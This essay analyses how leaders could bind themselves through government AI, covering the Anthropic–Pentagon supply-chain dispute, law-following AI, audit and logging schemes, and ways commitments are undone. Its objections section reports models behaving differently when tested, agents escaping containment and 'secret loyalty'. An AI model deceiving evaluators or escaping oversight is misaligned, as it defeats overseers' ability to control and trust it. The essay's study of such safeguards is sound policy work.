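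Making the waiver more burdensome to use would not solve this. Suppose that, on a single scale, a president loses 5 from an ordinary inconvenient refusal, loses 50 from a mistaken refusal during a missile attack, and gains 500 from using the army to cancel an election. A waiver with a burden of 20, perhaps from a public announcement and hearings, would deter casual use, but the president would still use it during an attack. Deterring the coup would require a burden above 500, and no president would then use the waiver to stop the missiles. A president who succeeded in canceling the election might also escape the hearings.

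The waiver should therefore never apply to some orders, such as those to use force against the legislature, the courts or an election. Constitutions already contain such exceptions. Germany's protects the Constitutional Court even in an emergency, and about 15 percent of emergency provisions worldwide explicitly forbid dissolving the legislature. The system might still mistake a lawful order for a prohibited one, so the list of prohibited orders would have to be short and precise.

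For other orders, Congress could borrow from the older designs by letting the president request a waiver but not grant it, much as a Roman consul could not appoint himself dictator. Forethought suggests requiring several parties to authorize some uses of autonomous weapons. *Chadha* would make it hard to give members of Congress a role in approving waivers, so a judge on call day and night might be a safer choice. For missile defense, where even a telephone call could take too long, the judge could approve a narrow waiver in advance.

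Each waiver could cover one kind of order and expire after a day or two, after which the system would automatically start refusing those orders again. The week that Ackerman allows a president is too long here, because an army could seize a capital in one night, whereas a court can later release people whom the government detained by mistake. Each extension could require a larger majority in Congress than the last, and the system could send the leaders of both parties a record of every order it carried out under the waiver.

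A president who found this procedure too slow might avoid it, as Fernández did when he governed by decree. The attorney general could issue an opinion that a disputed order was lawful, and technicians could add the opinion to the rules the system follows. The president would then get the same result without requesting a waiver, unless changing those rules required the same approval as a waiver.

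## Who controls the AI that governments use

Gordon Brown could hand control of interest rates to the Bank of England because he set them himself. A president could give up only part of the control over military AI, because companies, departments, Congress and the courts already hold the rest.

### Points of control

A company trains the model and writes the rules for its behavior. A government department buys the model, agrees on terms of use, and connects it to data and weapons. The president and department heads issue directives, Congress passes laws and provides the money, and courts review the results if someone sues.

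| Point of control | Who holds it in the United States | How a president can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and written rules of behavior | AI companies | Buy from another company, or use a model that anyone can download |
| Purchase and deployment | Departments | Give orders to their heads, or replace them |
| Directives | The president and department heads | Rescind them |
| Statutes and money | Congress | Veto new limits, or read existing ones narrowly |
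| Review | Courts | Act before anyone can sue |

When a company delivers an AI model to a government department, most control over the model passes to the department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how this works for Anthropic's model, Claude. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each version before the military uses it. After that the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read what users type. To change how the model behaves, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon also tests.

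Training can still make a model refuse a government's requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A government can avoid depending on a developer in this way by running a model that anyone can download. The Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them deferred resignation. Rozenshtein (2025) points out in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that Meta had no way to refuse.

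A department's own checks on AI may do little in practice. The Pentagon has a council on responsible AI, but it held no meetings between late 2024 and August 2025. By February 2026, the department had filled only three of its ten authorized responsible AI jobs. The Government Accountability Office made these findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

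### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

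That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. For example, an agency can legally buy many records about Americans from data brokers, and AI could combine millions of them into detailed profiles.

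In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential. He said the Act could force Anthropic to provide Claude without its usage restrictions.

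Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that this was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not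 object to that use. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's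 order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Lin's ruling gave Anthropic no right to set terms for the military. She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". A president who dislikes a company's limits can therefore buy from a competitor.

The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to pause the designation while the case continued, reasoning that judges should not manage the military's AI suppliers "during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

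Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas held that the person's motives do not matter. Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not use old versions forever. Katsas also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. He left it to the president and the defense secretary to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

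Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". She did not think Congress had meant it to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

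Katsas's reading could cause trouble for AI that defers to institutions. A company that trained a model to refuse unlawful orders would also be training it to sometimes deny the military a function. A defense secretary who disliked the refusals could arguably call that company a supply chain risk too, no matter how openly the company had described them.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still pending in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the designation remains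 in force. Other parts of the government were less wary of Anthropic. The National Security Agency and NASA started using its Mythos model in April, according to news reports cited in Lin's order.

### Should a company set the limits?

"All lawful uses" is a less firm limit than it sounds, because the person who decides what is lawful inside the executive branch usually works for the president. A company is outside the chain of command, so the president cannot fire its engineers for refusing. It also knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do. One AI company's dispute with the Pentagon was public, so millions of people learned that the Pentagon wanted the right to use AI in ways the company considered dangerous.

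Hegseth answered that voters had elected the president, not Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Having to do that during a missile attack would be absurd. A company that could switch off an army's AI would itself be a danger. Companies might also loosen their limits to win contracts, or tighten them to punish governments they disliked.

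These are good reasons not to give a company the final say, but they don't show that the president should have it. Voters also elect Congress, which could write both of Anthropic's limits into law. Hegseth's talk of a veto is also hard to reconcile with Lin's findings, since Anthropic had no way to stop an operation once the Pentagon had the model.

Competition further weakens the limits companies set. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". If four companies each independently had an even chance of refusing a demand, all four would refuse only one time in sixteen.

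The dispute is also a rare example of an administration reacting to a limit on its AI. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. By Posner and Vermeule's reasoning, an administration with no such plans would lose little by promising not to do these things, and could gain some trust. The Pentagon refused to make that promise to Anthropic. Perhaps it wanted to be free to change its mind, or perhaps it objected only to making the promise to a company. If it accepted the same limits from Congress, the second explanation would look more likely.

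### Directive 3000.09 and the defense bill

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires senior officials to review many of these weapons before development and again before the military fields them. It does not ban the weapons, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. All of these officials answer to the president, and a defense secretary can rewrite or cancel the directive without asking Congress.

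The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would write the review process into law, so a later secretary could not drop it. According to Liang, the draft would also require autonomous systems to comply with international law and the rules of engagement and to give their operators enough data to monitor them. The Pentagon would have to record failures and near misses, and its testing office would check that the systems worked in realistic conditions. The administration's budget request, however, would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

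Republicans on the committee accepted this text in June, though it came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. They may have agreed more easily because the rules leave the Pentagon a lot of room. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and the draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. The draft would therefore impose neither of the limits Anthropic had insisted on.

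The bill then stalled over Trump's war in Iran. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July, and a week later the House passed its own by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a first step toward combining the defense bill with a measure to keep the government open after December 11. Congress had not yet released the text, so it was unclear whether the AI rules would survive.

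Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Senate Republicans were becoming more open to a Democratic proposal that could block money for offensive operations against Iran while paying to replace munitions. If they accept it, Congress will have used its control of spending to limit a president during a war. Congress could attach conditions to money for military AI in the same way.

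### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won the House in November 2026, and Hakeem Jeffries is due to become speaker on January 3. Democrats can then summon officials to hearings, demand documents and refuse new money for military AI. They have an obvious reason to do so under a Republican president. Republicans have a reason to finish this year's defense bill before they lose the House, and Democrats can hold out for stronger rules if the December talks fail.

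The elections also gave Republicans more reason to want insurance. The Constitution bars Trump from winning a third term, and the party's defeat makes it easier to imagine a Democrat commanding the same AI in January 2029. Many Republican legislators will still be in Congress then, so they have more to gain than Trump does from limits that outlast him, though he can veto those limits.

Congress could reduce Trump's reasons for a veto by delaying the rules until the day the next president takes office. Neither party knows who that will be. Trump would give up nothing by signing, but the rules would not restrain him. Democrats might also lose interest in such a law if they became confident of winning in 2028. Rozenshtein says that both parties want presidential power when they control it.

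### What AI would add to a president's control

Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, argues that such practical difficulties have always restrained presidents more than the Constitution has. One person cannot follow what nearly three million employees are doing, and officials can stall, misread instructions or not know what the president wants.

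AI could remove much of that difficulty. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts that checks every government memo against the president's likely wishes. Presidents now have time to form views on perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could supply a presidential opinion on every wetlands permit and organic food label. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* has since made it easier for presidents to dismiss the officials at the top of agencies, and a system like this would help presidents direct those officials' staff.

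Rozenshtein describes four other ways AI would add to a president's power. AI-enabled attacks could keep the country in a constant state of emergency. Automated enforcement could catch every violation of laws that Congress wrote expecting officials to ignore minor violations. The government could flood the public with personalized messages. And secret military systems could act within seconds, long before Congress heard about it.

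A president could already use AI to control some of the government's work, but there is little evidence that this control could be complete. The Department of Government Efficiency used AI to sort emails, a much smaller task than running every agency. A model's decisions might also fail to reflect what the president wants, and the aides who trained it could slip in their own preferences. The president would then have less control than it seemed, and those aides would have some of their own.

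If Rozenshtein is right, a president would probably find it easier to give up this kind of control now, before any president has had it, than after years of relying on it. Rozenshtein suggests several limits, including an inspector general for AI and AI systems that themselves follow the law, but doubts that Congress could pass strong limits over a veto.

### Britain and China

In Britain, fewer separate institutions hold these points of control. The prime minister normally leads a majority in the House of Commons, so a government that wanted limits on its own AI could usually pass them into law, and the next government could repeal them. Courts can review ministers' decisions but cannot strike down an act of Parliament. The defence ministry sets rules for military AI in its own policy documents, which ministers can change. Parliament must renew the act that governs military discipline every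 five years, which gives it a regular chance to attach conditions. The ministry buys data and AI systems from American companies such as Palantir and Google, so the US government could influence some of what British forces use.

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. In September, a parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first.

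Burnham's proposal limits AI more than it limits prime ministers. A rule that humans must keep control does not specify which humans, so a system that obeyed only the prime minister would satisfy it. Independent checks might do more to restrain a leader, if the checkers could examine the government's own systems and publish their findings. Other governments would also notice if Britain abandoned an agreement its own prime minister had proposed.

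In China, Xi Jinping holds most of the points of control himself. The armed forces belong to the Communist Party, and he chairs the commission that commands them. The courts and the legislature also answer to the party. A 2017 law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work, and since 2023 public AI services have had to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese company that barred the military from two uses of its model, as Anthropic did, would have little hope of winning in court. Rozenshtein cites leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose system reads millions of social media posts a day and writes personalized replies. The government has used it against protest movements in Hong Kong.

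Even so, Xi has to worry about his generals. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior officer in the armed forces. Like any leader who fears only his subordinates, Xi might want AI that restrains them but not him. If he wanted to limit himself as well, he would first have to create a court or legislature that could defy him.

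## How AI could hold a leader to a commitment, and how the commitment could be undone

A court that defies a leader relies on soldiers and officials to carry out its rulings, and AI may take over much of their work. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposed that AI agents in government should be loyal to the officials who direct them, but only within the law.

### What law-following AI would do

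Existing law places duties on persons, and an AI system is not a person. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares telling an AI system to follow the law with telling a cow or a rock to follow it. O'Keefe and colleagues propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights.

They illustrate the problem with a prison warden who punishes a prisoner by ordering his medicine withheld, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law that applies to any "person". If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the state is often immune. They therefore want designers to build agents that refuse to break the law.

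The agents would not have to obey every law equally strictly. Constitutional law, the main criminal prohibitions and the basic rules against injuring people matter far more than the rules on jaywalking. O'Keefe and colleagues do not settle the full list of laws.

An AI agent also needs a way to judge whether an order is lawful. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but acting on an eccentric reading could do serious damage. It could instead predict what an honest court with all the evidence would decide, disregarding the possibility of a presidential pardon. This approach works less well for the many limits on presidents that courts never get to rule on.

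The law is often uncertain, so an agent that refused every order carrying some legal risk would be useless. Even a very accurate agent would wrongly refuse many lawful orders. Suppose a planning system receives 10,000 orders a year, of which 10 are unlawful. If it correctly refuses 99 percent of the unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the lawful ones, it will refuse about 110 orders, about 100 of them lawful.

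O'Keefe and colleagues want the government to test AI agents before giving them sensitive work. Congress could also declare any official action by an AI agent void unless the agent had first been shown to follow the law. A court could then void a tax audit by an untested agent, but voiding a military operation that had already happened would be of little use.

### Objections

An AI system that can recognize an unlawful order may still carry it out. AI's knowledge of the law is no longer the main obstacle. According to Lawfare's workshop proceedings, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while its later o3 model earned several A+ grades.

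In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns of "performative compliance", in which a system obeys the law during tests and breaks it once oversight weakens. She cites experiments in which AI models recognized that they were being evaluated and changed their behavior to pass. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an advanced system will respect the limits its designers set. According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed serious containment failures around the same time. Because a model may recognize a test, monthly tests with unlawful orders could give false comfort unless those orders look like ordinary work.

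Hernandez Delgado also asks whether such a system should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. Federal law bars troops from places where Americans are voting, but a system that followed only the letter might help a president station troops one street away. A system that followed the spirit would have to decide what the law is for, which she thinks requires the kind of moral judgment that law-following AI was supposed to avoid.

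A leader could also change the law first. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes how a head of state can gradually take control by filling the courts and legislature with supporters and passing laws that centralize power. He considers Venezuela the clearest example. An AI system that followed each new law would help the leader at every stage. Forethought's 2025 report on coups therefore recommends separately prohibiting acts that would help someone seize power but are not technically illegal.

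Davidson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried that AI could follow the law too well. American independence was illegal under British law, and an army of law-following machines might have prevented it. Davidson replied that people need some way to change the rules, but conceded that even a careful design might lock in too much. He pointed out that an automated army will either support or oppose a state that tries to secede, so its designers will have made that choice even if they never discussed it.

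He suggested that in a constitutional crisis the AI might weigh everyone's interests instead of following the letter of the law. But a leader could hardly make a credible commitment with a system whose behavior nobody could predict. A short list of forbidden orders avoids much of this problem, because a system can refuse to arrest legislators without taking a position on secession.

Another objection is that the president and the attorney general can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. An order that Donald Trump signed in February 2025 forbids the branch's employees to present a contradictory interpretation as the government's position. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI to reject an interpretation from the president or attorney general. If it can't, the attorney general could declare each order given to an AI system lawful, and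 the system would have to comply.

Relying on judges creates a smaller version of the same problem, because one judge's ruling could change the behavior of every government system at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of three judges chosen at random from around the country. Davidson would have the AI predict how the Supreme Court would rule if the justices were acting in good faith, so that justices who joined a coup couldn't make the AI support it too.

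### The parts of a working arrangement

Law-following AI would be only one part of a leader's commitment. Other people would have to know what the system should refuse, see what it did, and prevent the leader from changing it.

| Part | Whom it binds | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules of behavior | The supplier, and officials who might later deny what the rules were | Anyone can read the rules, but outside testers must check that the system follows them |
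| Approval by more than one office | Whoever gives the order, unless that person can dismiss the others | Whoever receives the record of approvals |
| Logs sent to an outside body | Everyone who uses the system | The outside body |
| Several suppliers | Mainly the suppliers | Engineers at rival companies |
| Outside consent for changes | The president, the departments and the suppliers | An auditor who can examine the system in use |

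Publishing the rules is harder for military systems, since an enemy could study them. Forethought's coup report proposes giving the full rules to several bodies, including legislators from all major parties, and publishing a version with the sensitive parts removed.

The same report suggests that orders to military AI should need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto the orders. The judge matters most, because needing the other officials' approval does not bind a president who can dismiss them all.

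Forethought's list of policy ideas includes making logs of AI use federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. The system would automatically flag suspicious uses to a court or a congressional committee. Suppliers cannot easily do this monitoring, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. The court or committee would also need to know that the logs were complete, so the Government Accountability Office could submit test orders without warning and check that each one appeared.

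Buying AI from several suppliers would protect the government against *secret loyalty*, in which a system passes its tests but covertly serves someone else, such as the head of the company that built it. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests letting one company's system control a military robot and giving another company's system the power to shut it down. But a choice of suppliers also helps a president who wants fewer limits, as when the Pentagon turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

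The law could require two AI systems to accept an order before anyone carries it out. If each has a 10 percent chance of accepting an unlawful order, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept it 1 percent of the time. If the president needs only one of them to accept, an unlawful order will get through 19 percent of the time. The real benefit of requiring both would be smaller, because companies train their systems in similar ways and the two would likely share some mistakes. The pair would also refuse more lawful orders than one system would alone.

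Requiring outside consent for changes restrains a president most directly. After the Government Accountability Office tested each new version of the system, a court like the one that approves intelligence surveillance could decide whether to allow it. The auditors could then check that the model in use is the approved one by comparing their digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the model. A department can also influence a model by giving it written instructions, so those would need the same approval.

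### Behind a veil of ignorance

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's coup report that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to want protections like these. They appeal to the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing a society's rules without knowing one's own place in it. An AI-enabled coup might leave one person in control, and generals, senators and company heads would then lose power. The people who helped with the coup might lose power as well, since the winner could replace them with AI. If none of them knows who would win, they should all want to prevent a coup.

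Suppose the winner gains 100 and every other powerful person loses 50. Someone with a 10 percent chance of winning can expect to lose 35, and should support the protections. But a sitting president already commands the army and may choose the AI it uses, so the president's chance could be higher. At 60 percent, the president can expect to gain 40. In this example, a selfish leader stops wanting protection once the chance of winning exceeds one in three.

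Presidents know that they are president, so the veil of ignorance hides much less from them than from a senator. They still don't know whether a general or a company head has a secretly loyal AI system. That uncertainty gives even a selfish president a reason to have outsiders inspect AI suppliers, but no reason to accept limits on presidential orders. Many leaders would not want sole power, and they could support the protections without imagining themselves in anyone else's position.

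Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections, but argue that one person cannot remove all of them. For example, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and legislators could resist losing access to information. It is also harder to find an excuse for removing measures that barely reduce productivity. And many leaders may be opportunists who would seize power if it were easy but would not spend years dismantling protections first.

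The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports only part of this reply. Anthropic kept its terms, but the publicity did not stop the Pentagon from designating the company a supply chain risk. The argument about opportunists seems stronger, because it does not depend on the protections stopping a determined leader.

The reply also addresses only how long protections last once they exist. To accept them in the first place, a sitting president still needs one of the older motives, such as winning powers from a distrustful legislature or fearing what a successor would do. The veil of ignorance may work better on legislators and generals, who could insist on the protections while the president still needs their help.

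### The exits

A leader who regrets the commitment can undo it without repealing the law, by changing the institutions around it.

The government could order a replacement model, perhaps for emergencies or testing, and gradually give it the original system's work. The original would still pass every inspection but would have little left to do. Congress could prevent this by applying the law's conditions to any system that plans military operations inside the country.

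Changing suppliers is more visible, but easier to defend as a way to save money or get better technology. A company that expects to lose its contract might also quietly loosen its system's rules to keep the contract.

Rewriting the rules can look like routine maintenance. A department might "clarify" that a ban on targeting political opponents does not cover people under criminal investigation, and then open investigations into those opponents. AI could make this easier. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce law as well as follow it, so they would help shape the rules that govern them. A president's AI could draft hundreds of small clarifications, far more than a legislative committee could read without AI of its own.

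A president could hide the logs from the public by classifying them, because presidents have broad power over what is secret. The law already lets a president limit notice of some covert actions to eight members of Congress. If only those eight could read the AI's reports, they might know about an abuse but not be free to discuss it.

Finally, a leader could appoint allies to the body the AI answers to, or disable it by leaving its seats empty. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed civil servants, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022, and more than 3,000 appeals piled up. Even if an AI system reported every unlawful order to such a board, the board could not act on them.

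### A president who wants out in year three

In a hypothetical case, Congress lets a president use AI to plan military operations inside the United States if the president accepts all five parts of the arrangement. The president signs the law in year one. A special court must consent to any change to the system, and the Government Accountability Office checks the system's fingerprint every month. The law allows a national security waiver, except for arresting political opponents.

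In year three, protests fill the capital, and the president orders the AI system to plan the arrest of the organizers. The system refuses and reports the order to the court. The president then looks for a way to undo the commitment.

| Step | Who must agree | Who would know | Cost with human staff | Cost with most staff replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the order declared lawful | The attorney general | The lawyers who draft the opinion | Lawyers may resign in protest | Very little |
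| Change the system without the court's consent | Technicians | The auditors, at their next check | A likely leak before the change is ready | A scandal after the auditors report |
| Classify the logs | Nobody | The court and committees that still receive them | Staff may complain to Congress | Suspicion among legislators |
| Buy a different system | Congress, if it needs new money, and a supplier | Legislators and rival bidders | Months of planning by hand | Months of dependence on the old system |
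| Fill the court with allies | The chief justice, who chooses its judges | Everyone | Probably more time than the president has left | The same |
| Repeal the law | Both chambers of Congress | Everyone | An open political fight | The same |

Human lawyers can block the first step. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify that parts of a secret surveillance program were lawful. George W. Bush renewed the program anyway, then agreed to change it after learning that Comey, the FBI director and other officials were ready to resign. If AI drafted the legal opinions, an attorney general willing to sign one would have few colleagues left who could threaten to resign.

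Even with that opinion, the president would need technicians to change the system. If the change requires forty people, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing or telling an outsider, the chance that all of them cooperate and keep quiet is about 13 percent. If AI does most of the work and only four people are needed, the chance rises to 81 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real people influence one another and a president can choose loyal ones. But the remaining staff would be a much weaker check, and the commitment would depend more on the court and the auditors.

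The effect of replacing human planners is harder to judge if the president buys a different system. If the planners were still in place, the president could switch the old system off while waiting for the new one, but some planners might refuse to prepare the arrests. If most of them were gone, the army could not plan without the old system, so the president would have to keep it until the replacement was ready. Replacing the planners would therefore make the commitment harder to leave for some months, but once the new system arrived, few people would be left to refuse tasks that it would carry out.

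If the auditors reported a secret change, Congress could refuse to pay for the system and the court could order the government to restore the old version, but neither would stop an operation already under way. With monthly checks, a president could have up to a month before anyone outside the executive branch noticed the change. Yoon Suk Yeol's soldiers reached South Korea's National Assembly within hours of his declaring martial law. The law could instead require the system's fingerprint to match the approved one before each domestic operation, as long as the court, not the president's staff, controlled the computer that made the comparison.
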